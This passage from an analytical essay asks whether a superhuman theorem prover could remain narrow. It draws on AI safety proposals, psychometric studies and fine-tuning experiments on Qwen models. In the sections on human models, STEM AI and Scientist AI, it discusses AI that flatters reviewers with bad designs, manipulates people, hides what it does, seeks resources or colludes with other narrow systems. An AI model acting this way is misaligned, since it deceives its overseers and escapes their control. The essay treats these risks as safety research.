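OpenAI said that the proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model, not from a system trained specifically for mathematics, equipped to search through proof strategies or aimed at this problem. But it did not name the model or disclose its training data, training methods or computing power. A general-purpose model could still have been trained on a very large number of mathematical problems. OpenAI had also tried the model on a collection of Erdős problems, and Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, warned that a success like this does not show all the times an AI has claimed a proof and been wrong.

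The mathematicians' comments suggest that the model used the skills that support Yudkowsky's argument. Arul Shankar read its reasoning and found that most of it went into looking for a counterexample, although most experts believed the conjecture. The model ran through many ideas quickly, then worked methodically once it reached the crucial one. Jacob Tsimerman, who had once looked for a counterexample himself, thought that AI systems might be able to explore difficult constructions for longer than people can without getting overwhelmed. Bloom credited the model's great patience and its familiarity with a vast range of mathematical techniques. None of them mentioned anything that required facts about people or computers. The surprising connection was between geometry and number theory, so a prover trained on the whole mathematical literature and nothing else could in principle have made it.

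Timothy Gowers offered a rough way to judge how deep the idea was. He considered the shortest set of hints, k bits long, that would let an expert rebuild the proof in time t. An expert without the hints could try every possible set, so the difficulty is roughly 2ᵏ + t, and each extra bit doubles the first term. Gowers guessed that the unit distance proof needed fairly few hints, and that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof on a closely related Erdős problem would have needed many more. If he was right, the result resembles the work of the shallow prover that Yudkowsky thought possible, with its wide memory and long search, even though a general-purpose model produced it.

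Gowers also bet that AI would soon solve problems that were harder to explain away, and the announced proofs on Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis followed within months. Claude, the model behind the Riemann proof, is also general-purpose. A defender of narrow provers can reply that the leading companies sell general-purpose models, so they put most of their computing power and their best researchers into them. On this view, general-purpose models lead in mathematics because developers chose to build them, and their lead doesn't show that a narrow system with the same resources would have failed.

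Some made-up numbers illustrate how much this reply matters. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that general capability is necessary for the strongest mathematics. If it is necessary, general models are certain to lead, and if it isn't, they might still have a 90 per cent chance of leading because more money went into them. Seeing them lead should then raise this person's estimate that general capability is necessary from 50 to only about 53 per cent.

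The same reply applies to autonomy. In July OpenAI disclosed that the model behind the unit distance proof had shown unwanted behaviour during limited internal use. But OpenAI also said it had designed the model to work autonomously for very long periods. So the model had both mathematical skill and autonomy at least partly because OpenAI wanted both.

The record is still fairly strong evidence for the weaker claim. Anyone who wanted the best available mathematical AI in 2026 had good reason to use a general-purpose model, with whatever other abilities its developer had given it. Harmonic's attempt to put mathematics first is closer to a test of whether strong formal reasoning requires general capability. It is an uneven test, though, because Harmonic has far less money than the largest developers, which could explain the result if its prover falls behind. If the prover keeps up and turns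 out to be incapable of much besides mathematics, it will be very hard to argue that general capability is necessary.

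## The case that the two separate only by deliberate design

Supporters of a third position agree that a strong prover could be narrow, but they don't expect ordinary training to produce one. Developers would have to choose narrowness before training, and they would probably give up some performance or money to get it.

Ordinary training tends to give language models broad abilities. Aguirre (2025) explains in *Keep the Future Human* that developers train a language model mainly to predict words, but text contains the results of many different tasks, and a model has to learn something about all of them to predict it well. People then reward the model for many kinds of help, which broadens it further. A developer who wants a narrow theorem prover therefore has to start from something other than a model trained this way, or limit the model's knowledge by filtering its training data or removing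 parameters after training.

### Systems that do not model people

In early 2019, Kumar and Garrabrant argued in *Thoughts on Human Models* that safety researchers should work harder on advanced AI that does not model people. Both were associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI risk, and Kumar also worked at DeepMind. They used "human model" to mean any model of people's values, preferences or thinking, such as one that predicts whether a person would approve of an outcome. Most safety approaches relied on such models because people find it hard to write down exactly what they want.

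One of their reasons for avoiding human models concerns audits. Suppose an AI designs a transit system for a new city, and people review the design. If the AI knows about transport and nothing about people, a design that looks good probably is good. If it also knows what reviewers like, it may have found a bad design that appeals to them. Let G mean that the design is good and L that reviewers like it. Then

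P(G | L) = P(L | G)P(G) / [P(L | G)P(G) + P(L | not G)P(not G)].

Suppose, hypothetically, that half of all designs are good, and that reviewers like 90 per cent of the good ones and 5 per cent of the bad ones. A design they like then has about a 95 per cent chance of being good. If the AI's knowledge of reviewers leads them to like 50 per cent of the bad designs, that chance falls to about 64 per cent.

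This worry hardly applies to a proof, because the kernel that checks it has no preferences to exploit. It applies much more to a specification, because people have to read it and decide whether it expresses what they want.

Kumar and Garrabrant also thought that programming mistakes would do less harm in a system that knew little about people. Accidentally reversing the sign of the system's objective would be less harmful if the objective was puzzle-solving than if it was human welfare. And a system that went wrong could manipulate people, or hide what it was doing, much more easily if it had a good psychological model of the mistakes people make.

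They raised serious difficulties with their own proposal. One is usefulness, since it is unclear how people would use a superhuman theorem prover to produce a better future. Another is that even abstract puzzles contain some information about the people who set them. Turning a vague wish into a precise specification may also require a model of the person who has the wish. Finally, human thinking may be the best pattern for an AI to copy, and copying it may bring in a lot of information about people.

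The last difficulty is the most serious because it affects how good a prover can be at proving. The other difficulties mostly affect what people can do with the prover, and people can reduce them by writing the specifications themselves.

Kumar and Garrabrant concluded that developers should decide early whether to build AIs that model people, and then either do it very well or not at all. They expected an AI trained in an automatically generated virtual world to be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. So they thought separation was possible but depended on how developers chose to train the AI.

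### What the feedback teaches

*Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) records a debate on the proposal between Garrabrant and Rohin Shah of DeepMind. Shah began by arguing that how much an AI learns about people depends mainly on its task, not on where its feedback comes from. Garrabrant persuaded him that feedback matters too. A reward based only on results can be fairly independent of human psychology, but if people also judge how the AI reached its results, it picks up information about the judges. Using a number he admitted he had made up, Shah guessed that judging the process would give a physics system ten times as much information about people but make almost no difference for a marketing system.

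A prover rewarded by Lean's kernel is judged only on results. Nobody guides its reasoning, so that reasoning may become very strange and hard to oversee. Garrabrant accepted this risk. He thought it differed in kind from the risk of human models, and wanted researchers to study both.

By then his main argument was about inspection. He thought that with perhaps twenty years of work, people might learn to look inside a system and tell thoughts about physics from thoughts about people, but he saw no hope of telling whether a system that modelled people was helping or manipulating them. A complete ban on human models would therefore make inspection much easier. The argument holds only if inspectors can reliably tell the two kinds of thought apart, and the developers of a prover would need to know that they can before relying on it.

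Garrabrant and Shah also disagreed about what would have happened if nobody had ever worried about AI safety. Garrabrant suggested that developers would have built something closer to his preferred systems. Shah replied that they would have turned to human feedback anyway, because it is much easier than writing down a reward, and Garrabrant conceded that Shah was probably right. The general-purpose models that followed support Shah's view, which is evidence against separation by default.

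### STEM AI

A related 2020 proposal, STEM AI, would confine a model to science, technology, engineering and mathematics by training it only on abstract problems in these subjects. Developers would also use transparency tools to examine the model's internal processing and check that it wasn't processing anything else. Without a detailed representation of people, the model should be much worse at tricking them.

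Its proponents acknowledge that confinement may not be enough. A model that reasons only about technical problems could design a second model that reasons about other things. If it were capable enough, it might also develop goals, such as acquiring resources, that conflict with what people want. One remedy is to prevent the model from searching internally for ways to achieve a goal. Another is to allow only short-sighted search, in which the model optimizes only for its current step. The first would be very hard to apply to a prover, because its whole function is to search.

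Shah thought the approach was less risky for systems somewhat smarter than people, but for far smarter systems it frightened him more than the alternatives. If such a system sought more resources, it would have a reason to learn about the outside world, and it could learn about people very quickly.

STEM AI's proponents also doubt its usefulness for safety. It might cure major diseases, but it couldn't help align other AIs with human goals, because it is safe only as long as it doesn't reason about people. It could even make matters worse by giving people the technology to build more advanced AI without a better understanding of how to control it. This objection only partly applies to a prover, which can contribute to safety wherever the specification doesn't have to describe how people behave.

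A prover trained only on mathematics would also be narrower than STEM AI. A model that studies engineering would learn how computers and electricity grids work, so leaving information about people out of its training data would limit its ability to persuade much more than its ability to carry out cyber attacks.

### Removing goals or removing knowledge

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe three pillars of agency: affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness, and intelligence, which includes both knowledge and reasoning. They claim that a system needs all three to escape human control, so removing any one would deal with most of the danger.

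Their proposed Scientist AI would keep broad knowledge and remove goals. One part, the world model, would generate theories T to explain the observed data D, and give each a probability. The other part would estimate how likely an answer Y is, given a question X, by averaging over the theories:

P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, T) · P(T | D), summed over all T.

According to the world model, each question has one correct probability. A perfectly trained system therefore could not choose an answer for its effect on the world, though a real system would only approximate this.

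A formal-only reasoner is close to the reverse, because it keeps the goal and the problem-solving ability but lacks knowledge of the world. Bengio and colleagues call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal, and give the example of a chess program, which prefers winning. A prover trained to get its proofs accepted has a goal in the same sense. Bengio and colleagues think such narrow agents might operate safely if their capabilities are limited enough, but they don't consider them free of risk and warn that several narrow systems could collude.

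Someone could ask the Scientist AI to help design a biological weapon or write propaganda. A user could also turn it into an agent by asking what an agent would do to reach some goal, carrying out the answer, reporting what happened and asking again. Bengio and colleagues would use another copy of the system to block answers that are too likely to cause harm, and they add that technical measures need support from laws and treaties. Using a formal-only reasoner in the same loop would achieve much less, because the user would have to supply the facts about the world in a form it could use.

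Removing knowledge therefore protects better against the five dangerous capabilities, but removing goals leaves a more useful system. A Scientist AI could help write the world models and specifications that a narrow prover can't, and the prover could then find the proofs. Nobody has shown that either design works at the required scale. When Bengio and colleagues wrote their paper, researchers had tried the necessary Bayesian methods only on short theories in particular fields. Their short-term plan was to fine-tune an existing frontier model, so they would again be starting from a broad system.

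Aguirre's division fits a prover better because it separates breadth from skill. He distinguishes autonomy, or independence of action; generality, or breadth of scope; and intelligence, or competence at cognitive tasks. He considers systems that are high in all three the most dangerous, and he wants developers to build "Tool AI" that avoids that combination. A superhuman prover would be very high in intelligence and low in generality, with as much autonomy as its developers allowed. It would also fit his description of narrow AI, which gives surprising results within a predictable scope.

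But these definitions don't show that a developer can raise one property without raising the others. If very hard proofs turn out to require a lot of autonomy, a prover would already have two of Aguirre's three properties, and its safety would depend entirely on it staying narrow.

### The price of restraint

A developer who restricts a model may lose to one who doesn't, perhaps because the restricted model is worse at proving theorems. Shah thought it far easier for an AI to learn reasoning from people than to discover it alone. A narrow prover may also earn less, even if its proofs are just as good. Aguirre describes companies competing to automate human labour and capture a large share of the world's annual economic output of about $100 trillion. A system that only proves theorems can't do most of that labour. Bengio and colleagues add that competition between companies and between countries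 selects for more autonomous systems.

A reader of the debate Bensinger published asked why AI companies would use such careful methods when others gave better results sooner and more cheaply. Shah replied that he and Garrabrant knew about these incentives and probably agreed on how strong they were. He imagined Garrabrant would add that any plan would involve some hard step. Shah's reply is candid but doesn't explain how to carry out that step.

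Regulation could change the incentives. Aguirre proposes strict liability, under which developers pay for harm even if they were not careless, for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. More limited systems would get a safe harbour from this liability and lighter oversight, which would give a narrow prover a commercial advantage. His proposed caps on computing power would help less, because they limit the amount of computation regardless of what the model learns, and so could stop a narrow superhuman prover along with a general-purpose model. The reader who asked about incentives also doubted that regulators could write specific rules about technical differences in training. Bengio and colleagues think only global coordination can end the race, though they hope it will be easier to agree on if safer systems can supply many of the benefits.

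State funding is another possibility, and Aguirre favours more public and non-profit development. A public body doesn't need to profit from its prover, but it may still see little point in paying for one that frontier models will soon match, as ARIA's change of plan showed.

The most convincing reply is that some tasks need only a narrow system. Shah cited AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as evidence that AI can do superhuman scientific work without people in the process. A biologist who wants a protein's shape has little reason to care whether the program can do anything else, and someone who needs a proof about login software is in much the same position. A narrow prover is good enough if it can prove the required theorem at a reasonable price, even if other systems are better. If only a general-purpose model can prove the theorem, the competitive objection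 still applies in full.

### Where the three positions part

The three positions lead to different predictions about people, about today's models and about systems that nobody has built.

| Question | A strong prover can stay narrow | Formal skill brings general capability | The two separate only by design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does mathematical talent in people come apart from other abilities? | Often | Rarely | Partly |
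| Does training on mathematics and code improve other reasoning? | Only on similar tasks | Widely | Depends on the starting model and the data |
| Does reasoning training bring persuasion and situational awareness? | No | Yes, as skill grows | Yes, if the model already knows about people and AI |
| What can specialized provers do outside proving? | Very little | More as they improve | Whatever they keep from the model they started as |
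| Is searching for proofs a form of planning? | Only within mathematics | Yes, and it transfers | It transfers once the model has world knowledge |
| Do large proof projects need autonomy? | No, short tasks are enough | Yes | Less if people divide the work, at some cost |
| Can verifying software be separated from attacking it? | Yes | No | Partly, by limiting knowledge and tools |
| Does mathematical skill sit in separable parts of a model? | Largely | No | Only if training encourages it |
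| Can a reasoner be strong without world knowledge? | Yes | No | Yes, but at a higher price |

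## Whether mathematical talent comes apart from other abilities in people

Psychologists have tested people's mathematics alongside their vocabulary, memory and spatial reasoning for more than a century. People who do well in mathematics tend to do well on the other tests too, but the link is loose. It is harder to determine whether a link between abilities in people has any bearing on machines.

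### The general factor

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarize this pattern with a statistical quantity called the general factor of intelligence, or g, which typically accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the differences between people on a given test. g describes these correlations but doesn't explain them. A shared brain mechanism could produce them, and so could good health or good schools, which help with almost everything.

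*Non-g Factors Predict Educational and Occupational Criteria* (Coyle, 2018) reports a correlation of 0.78 between g and scores on the SAT and ACT, two American college admissions tests that cover mathematics and verbal skill. (A correlation of 1 means that the two rise together perfectly, and 0 means that neither helps to predict the other.) Mathematical ability also correlates with spatial ability. In a study of 310 young children who had scored high in arithmetic, described in the review *Cognitive and Neural Correlates of Mathematical Giftedness in Adults and Children*, mathematical and spatial scores correlated at 0.73 for girls and 0.76 for boys. None of these tests involves skills such as persuading people or planning crimes, and the correlations with those skills are probably lower.

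Suppose, for illustration, that mathematical ability and some other ability correlate at r = 0.6, and that scores on both follow a bell curve. Psychologists measure distance from the average in standard deviations. For people who are x standard deviations above average in mathematics, the other ability has

mean = r · x and spread = √(1 − r²).

About one person in 30,000 is 4 or more standard deviations above average in mathematics. If another ability has a correlation of 0.6 with mathematical ability, people at the 4 standard deviation level will average 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 standard deviations above the mean in it, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8. The typical member of this group is better at the other skill than about 99 people in 100. Only about one in 44 is as exceptional in it as in mathematics, and about one in 740 is below average.

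High mathematical skill therefore predicts other skills without guaranteeing them. As far as people are concerned, this evidence favours the opponents of narrow provers. Nearly all of these mathematicians are good at persuasion, and someone who persuades better than 99 per cent of people can do plenty of harm. Defenders can cite the same numbers to show that hardly any of them are as good at persuasion as at mathematics, but safety depends on how persuasive they are, not on which talent is greater.

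The formula assumes that the correlation is as strong among the very able as among everyone else. Coyle describes theories on which it is weaker at the top, because abilities become more specialized at higher levels. If the correlation there were only 0.3, these mathematicians' average in the other skill would fall to 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and about one in ten of them would be below average in it.

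### Precocious mathematicians

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in 1971, is the best-known attempt to follow such people through life. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* describes the study's plan to follow more than 5,000 talented people, in five groups, for 50 years. Researchers found four of the groups by giving the SAT to pupils of about 12. The test is meant for much older students, so it can separate a very able child from an extraordinary one. The fifth group is made up of leading graduate students in science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

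David Lubinski, Camilla Benbow and their colleagues added each child's mathematical and verbal scores to measure ability level, and used the difference between the scores to measure "tilt". According to Coyle, level predicted how much these people achieved as adults, for instance in income and education, while tilt predicted their field. Those who leaned towards mathematics more often earned science degrees and patents, while those who leaned towards words more often published books or became journalists.

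A person can have a tilt towards mathematics and still be good with words. *Exploring the Relationship between Cognitive Ability Tilt and Job Performance* compares a person who scores 800 in mathematics and 600 in verbal skill on the SAT with one who scores 500 and 300. Both have a tilt of 200 points towards mathematics, but the first is far better with words. The study's finding on tilt is therefore mainly about what gifted people choose to do with their lives, and it doesn't show that the mathematicians among them were bad at anything.

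Some gifted children do have distinct ability profiles. In a study also covered by the review of mathematical giftedness, Benbow and Minor tested 144 precocious 13-year-olds. They classed 106 as precocious in mathematical reasoning, 20 in verbal reasoning and 18 in both. The mathematical group did better on spatial and non-verbal reasoning, and the verbal group did better on verbal tests and general knowledge. The group sizes depend partly on whom the researchers recruited, but a moderate correlation between mathematical and verbal ability would produce a small overlap. At a correlation of 0.6, about 19 per cent of the people in the top 1 per cent for mathematics would also be in the top 1 per cent for verbal skill, compared with 1 per cent of the general population.

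Coyle also looked at the part of a mathematics score that g doesn't predict. It was associated with higher mathematical ability on a separate test, as expected, and with lower verbal ability. He thinks the reason is that teenagers who spend more time on mathematics have less time for reading. Some of the negative association may come from the method, because removing what two abilities share tends to make the correlation between the remainders more negative. But his explanation is plausible, and it attributes the association to limited time rather than a conflict between the skills themselves.

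Calculating savants are a striking human example of an isolated skill. Some can name the weekday of a distant date within seconds yet need help with daily life. But calculation is only a small part of mathematics, and even arithmetic involves more than one skill. *The componential nature of arithmetical cognition* reviews brain imaging studies in which estimating an answer and calculating it exactly engaged different areas. A savant could be exceptionally good at one of these skills and still be unable to prove a theorem.

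Calendar calculation doesn't depend on autism either. Minati and Sigala (2013), in *Effective Connectivity Reveals Strategy Differences in an Expert Calculator*, scanned a gifted calendar calculator who is not autistic. Calculating close dates, which this person had practised a great deal, relied mostly on areas towards the back of the brain and in the temporal lobes, while calculating remote, less practised dates relied mostly on areas at the front. Minati and Sigala attribute this difference to long practice. Savants are therefore decent evidence that a person can become superb at a routine in isolation, but finding a hard proof is far from routine.

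### Mathematics and language in the brain

Brain-scan studies test reasoning closer to the kind that provers do. In *Origins of the brain networks for advanced mathematics in expert mathematicians*, Amalric and Dehaene (2016) scanned 15 professional mathematicians and 15 equally qualified specialists in the humanities. The participants listened to short statements and had four seconds to decide whether each was true, false or meaningless. Most statements came from algebra, analysis, topology and geometry. The rest were about nature and history, such as whether the ancient Greeks enslaved citizens who couldn't pay their debts.

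The mathematicians found the two kinds of statement about equally hard, and got 63 per cent right on one and 65 per cent on the other. But the mathematical statements activated a network in the frontal, parietal and temporal lobes that also responds to simple numbers and barely overlaps with the areas that handle sentences and general knowledge. This is good evidence that expert mathematicians don't use the brain's language areas to do mathematics.

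The finding is weaker evidence that mathematicians use brain areas devoted to mathematics alone. The network coincides with the multiple-demand system, a set of areas that become active during many kinds of difficult problem solving. Amalric and Dehaene doubt that these areas are fully general, because the easiest mathematics activated them more than the hardest questions about history and nature. But a question such as whether the Greeks enslaved debtors requires only knowledge and a little inference, so the comparison doesn't test planning, which is the ability that matters here.

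Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, scanned healthy adults and found that their language areas responded little or not at all to the demands of logical puzzles. Puzzles about finding a rule engaged the multiple-demand system, while deduction engaged areas outside both that system and the language network. The researchers also tested two people with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. Both understood sentences no better than chance, but they could still work out the rule behind a list of numbers or complete a pattern of shapes.

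The preprint *A human brain network specialized for abstract formal reasoning* describes a group of frontal areas that respond to deduction, rule-finding, and multiplication and division, and that are distinct from the networks for language, physical reasoning and reasoning about other people. Persuasion depends on reasoning about other people, so this is the best support among the brain studies for the idea of a narrow prover.

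But separate brain areas don't imply independent abilities. The heart and lungs are separate organs, yet people with healthy hearts tend to have healthy lungs. The patients with aphasia had also learned to reason long before they lost their language, and Kean and colleagues leave open whether children need language to learn logic. A developer who wants to leave something out of a prover's training needs to know what is required to learn the skill, as well as what the finished skill uses.

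### Practical intelligence and rationality

The psychologist Robert Sternberg distinguishes practical intelligence from the analytical intelligence that IQ tests measure, a distinction that would explain the stock figure of the absent-minded professor. Practical intelligence is the ability to understand one's surroundings and act well in them. It draws on tacit knowledge, which people pick up without being taught, such as how to win over a difficult boss.

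Linda Gottfredson, another psychologist, rejected the theory in *Dissecting Practical Intelligence Theory* (2003). According to the abstract in ERIC, an index of education research, she argued that its main propositions are plausible only if one ignores considerable contrary evidence, and that its empirical claims rest largely on selective reporting. Sternberg published a reply that year, and Gottfredson answered it. *Is practical intelligence a real ability separate from general intelligence*, a book chapter on Riot IQ's website, agrees with Gottfredson. It attributes the existence of clever but impractical people to the imperfect correlation between abilities, and to motivation and personality. The worked example above at least partly supports this explanation, since even a correlation of 0.6 produces a few brilliant mathematicians who are below average at something else, without a second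 kind of intelligence.

This dispute matters less for provers than it might seem, because tacit knowledge comes from experience on either view. If Gottfredson is right, people with high g learn how to handle a boss faster than others do, but they still have to meet a boss, or hear or read about one. A system trained only on formal statements would have had no such experience.

Keith Stanovich separates intelligence from rationality, roughly how well people form beliefs and make decisions. *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (Stanovich and West, 2008) reports seven studies in which many well-known biases did not correlate with cognitive ability. Cleverer students were as likely as others to change their choice when researchers described the same options differently. BPS's *What intelligence tests miss* adds that "myside bias", the habit of favouring one's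 own side when weighing evidence, is almost independent of intelligence in university samples.

Other biases did correlate with ability. Stanovich and West found that more able people were less prone to belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows. They also did better on a famous puzzle that asks which of four cards could show that a rule is false. Both tasks test logic, so their correlation with test scores is unsurprising. *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne, 2021) reports that measures of rationality as a whole correlate positively with the ability to solve novel problems. University samples may understate the correlation because admissions exclude most people with low scores.

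Most likely, formal reasoning helps people avoid errors they recognize as formal problems, but does much less for the rest of their judgement. This is some evidence against the view that a great prover must also be a great planner. It isn't very reassuring, though, because someone with biased judgement can still commit fraud competently.

### What practice changes

The correlations so far show whether people who are good at one skill tend to be good at others. A developer wants to know what happens to other skills when training improves one. Skills can be strongly correlated across people even if improving one has no effect on the others. For example, tall children tend to have large feet, but enlarging a child's feet would not make the child taller.

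*Cognitive Training* (Gobet and Sala, 2022) reviews the evidence on training in people and distinguishes near transfer, as when studying algebra helps with geometry, from far transfer, as when it helps with Chinese. The evidence comes from a combined analysis of 14 earlier meta-analyses, with nearly 22,000 participants, on memory exercises, video games, music, chess and games that involve physical exercise. The training produced near transfer. The average far-transfer effect was 0.12 standard deviations before corrections, but it fell to zero when Gobet and Sala counted only studies whose comparison group had also done some activity and corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

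A more recent review, *The effectiveness of serious games for training of attention and executive functions*, is slightly less negative. It found consistent improvement on tasks similar to those trained and occasional gains in schoolwork such as mathematical fluency, but some of those gains may have come from motivation.

If practice has so little effect on distant skills, a common cause such as genes, health or schooling probably explains the general factor better than the idea that mathematics makes people better at everything else. This counts against Yudkowsky's argument that skill at searching in one domain carries over to others.

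It doesn't refute the argument, for two reasons. None of the programmes that Gobet and Sala cover resembles ten years of advanced mathematics, and only three chess samples met their stricter standard. More importantly, the participants already had general minds before the training. A few weeks of memory exercises may add nothing to the abilities people already have from evolution and childhood. A model trained from scratch has to get all its abilities from training, and studies of people can't show how general those abilities will be.

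### From people to machines

A correlation describes only the population in which it was measured. In a school where every pupil studies French and mathematics, marks in the two subjects will usually correlate. A new pupil who knows no French will fail the French exam however good she is at mathematics. This doesn't contradict the correlation, which was measured among pupils who had all taken French lessons.

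Like the pupils who took the lessons, every mathematician whom psychologists have tested has a body and has learned to get around in the physical world. They all grew up among other people, arguing with their parents and working out whom to trust. They want food, company and usually some recognition, which gives them reasons to plan and persuade. No study of people includes a mathematician without this background, so none can show how much of a mathematician's persuasiveness comes from it and how much from mathematical talent. A prover trained only on formal statements would have none of this background.

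The worked example fails for another reason when the prover is superhuman. No human has ever been 10 standard deviations above average in mathematics, so nobody has checked the formula's prediction that a system at that level would be 6 above average in the other skill. Chess programs are already an exception to the formula, because they play far better than any person but can't persuade anyone.

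The evidence for separation in people is just as hard to apply to language models. Morfoisse, Becuwe and colleagues (2026), in *Initial organization and progressive expansion of the math-responsive brain network*, scanned children once a year from the end of preschool. Even at five or six, sentences about mathematics and sentences about social life activated different areas, much as they do in adults, so the human brain seems to separate the two before school begins. Language models don't develop this way. As MIT's *Separating logic and language* points out, models like ChatGPT and Claude learn entirely from text, yet they imitate some kinds of human reasoning convincingly. Their mathematics may be much more mixed up with what they have learned about people than a mathematician's is.

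Coyle thinks teenagers divide into mathematical and verbal because their time is limited. That limit is also weaker for a large developer, which can train one model on more algebra and more novels than anyone could read in a lifetime. The human correlations might be a fair first guess about such a model, which resembles the pupils who took every subject, but they are a very poor guess about a prover trained only on theorems. Researchers can control what a model trains on and then test it on something else, which they could not do with a child.

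## Whether training on mathematics and code improves other reasoning

Several groups have trained language models further on mathematics or code alone and compared their scores in other subjects before and after. Gains in almost every subject would suggest that formal skill brings general capability, while gains only on similar tasks would suggest that a theorem prover would naturally be narrow.

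The mathematics in these experiments is informal. The problems are in ordinary language, many come from school competitions, and each has a short final answer that a program can compare with the correct one. None of the models had to write a Lean proof. Developers also use SFT and RL with verifiable rewards to train provers, so the results are relevant to formal proving, but they are indirect evidence.

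### One model trained in two ways

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 openly available models tuned for reasoning. Most of those that did well in mathematics did not carry their gains over to other subjects. The training method seemed to matter most. All nine models they compared that were trained with supervised fine-tuning got worse at tasks that need little reasoning, such as answering questions about a passage, while five of the six trained with reinforcement learning improved.

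This comparison isn't entirely fair to SFT. Seven of the nine SFT models started from versions already trained to follow instructions, so they had more existing ability to lose. All six RL models started from raw base models, which have learned only to predict text and so often answer questions badly.

Huan and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment on one base model, Alibaba's 14-billion-parameter Qwen3-14B-Base, using about 47,000 mathematics problems. For the SFT version, a larger Qwen model wrote example solutions, and the researchers kept those with correct answers. For the RL version, the model attempted each problem 16 times, and the reward depended only on the final answer. The scores below are percentages.

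| Test | What it covers | Before | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 9.3 | 37.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH500 | Varied mathematics problems | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad mathematics | 27.9 | 25.0 | 33.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
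| ACPBench | Planning puzzles | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA | Healthcare exams | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| CoQA | Questions about a passage | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval | Spotting false statements | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

RL raised all twelve scores. SFT raised three of the four mathematics scores, along with science and planning, and lowered the rest. The RL scores look like strong evidence that training on mathematics improves reasoning in general, but mostly because of two of the tests.

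### What the Transferability Index measures

Huan and colleagues summarize such results with a Transferability Index. For each group of tests, they calculate the average relative gain:

ΔR = average of (score after − score before) / score before.

The index for a group of tests is then

TI = 100 × ΔR(group) / ΔR(mathematics).

An index of 100 means scores on the other tests improved by the same proportion as scores on the mathematics tests. Zero means no average improvement, and a negative index means the model got worse on the other tests.

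For the RL model, the relative gains on the four mathematics tests are 328, 309, 45 and 21 per cent, which average 176. On the four tests of other reasoning, from GPQA-Diamond to HeadQA, they are 35, 37, 511 and 7 per cent, which average 148. The index is therefore about 84. Huan and colleagues report 79.6, which differs slightly from the value their own table gives. The 511 per cent gain is on ACPBench, where the base model scored only 10.7, and without that test the index falls from 84 to about 15.

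The table also lists the RL model's average for other reasoning as 60.0, but its four scores average 51.0. The 60.0 must be an error, because the table lists the RL model's average lead over the better SFT score as 5.1 points, which fits the four scores.

Dividing by the starting score makes the index unstable. Huan and colleagues trained another SFT version on shorter solutions, which the larger model wrote without reasoning at length first. Its mathematics average rose only from 27.7 to 32.3, yet its index for other reasoning is 741.5, because the index divides by the small gain in mathematics. The index is also undefined when a base model scores zero on a test, as two models in their wider comparison did on AIME.

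### Planning skill or answer format

Training on mathematics may not have taught the model to plan. ACPBench tests knowledge of actions and their effects in standard planning puzzles, and Huan and colleagues used only its multiple-choice questions. If each question has four options, random guessing would score about 25. The base model scored 10.7, which suggests that it often failed to give an answer the scoring program could recognize.

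The other SFT version gives a stronger reason to doubt that better mathematical reasoning caused the jump in planning. Its AIME 2024 score rose only from 13.0 to 16.0, the smallest gain of the three trained models, but its planning score on ACPBench rose the most, to 69.3.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found further evidence of this in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They tested the same base model with a different set-up, and it scored 54.3 on ACPBench. After RL on nearly the same mathematics problems, it scored 66.1, a gain of about 12 points instead of 55. So most of the 55-point gain probably came from learning how to answer, or from how Huan and colleagues ran the test. The remaining 12 points may reflect better planning, at least in puzzles whose rules are stated in the question.

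The RL model's index of 29 for the last four tests has a similar weakness, because most of it comes from CoQA, on which the base model scored 10.0. Without CoQA, the index is about 5.

The gains in science and programming are more convincing, at 15 and 11 points from reasonable starting scores. Both subjects are close to mathematics, since many science questions need calculation and programming needs the same care with exact rules. The gains are therefore good evidence of transfer to related subjects, but weak evidence of transfer to anything like persuasion or real-world planning.

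### Forgetting under SFT

Much of what researchers call forgetting after SFT on mathematics may be a change in how the model answers rather than a loss of other skills. SFT may therefore be less useful than it appears to someone who wants a narrow prover.

Huan and colleagues give an example in which the user asks for a resignation email and wants the model to repeat the request before writing it. The RL model does both. The SFT model repeats the same reasoning about the instructions for more than 3,000 tokens (words or word fragments) and never delivers the email. It correctly works out that the email should be polite, state a leaving date and offer help with the handover, but it keeps reasoning instead of writing it.

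Some of the scores are also too low for lost knowledge to explain. Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained two models with SFT on mathematics, and both scored 0.0 on HaluEval, whose questions have yes-or-no answers. A model that knew nothing could get many of these questions right by guessing.

Alibaba's own finished version of Qwen3-14B provides the clearest comparison, because users can switch its long reasoning on or off without changing its parameters. Huan and colleagues found that switching the reasoning on lowered the model's HaluEval score from 70.7 to 5.5 and its instruction-following score from 90.5 to 42.9, although its knowledge was the same. A developer who saw only the lower scores might conclude that training had made the model narrow, but a user could restore the higher scores by switching the reasoning off.

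A low score after narrow training is therefore poor evidence that a model has lost a dangerous ability, although SFT may destroy some knowledge permanently. The same caution applies to any loss of skill in models fine-tuned on Lean proofs.

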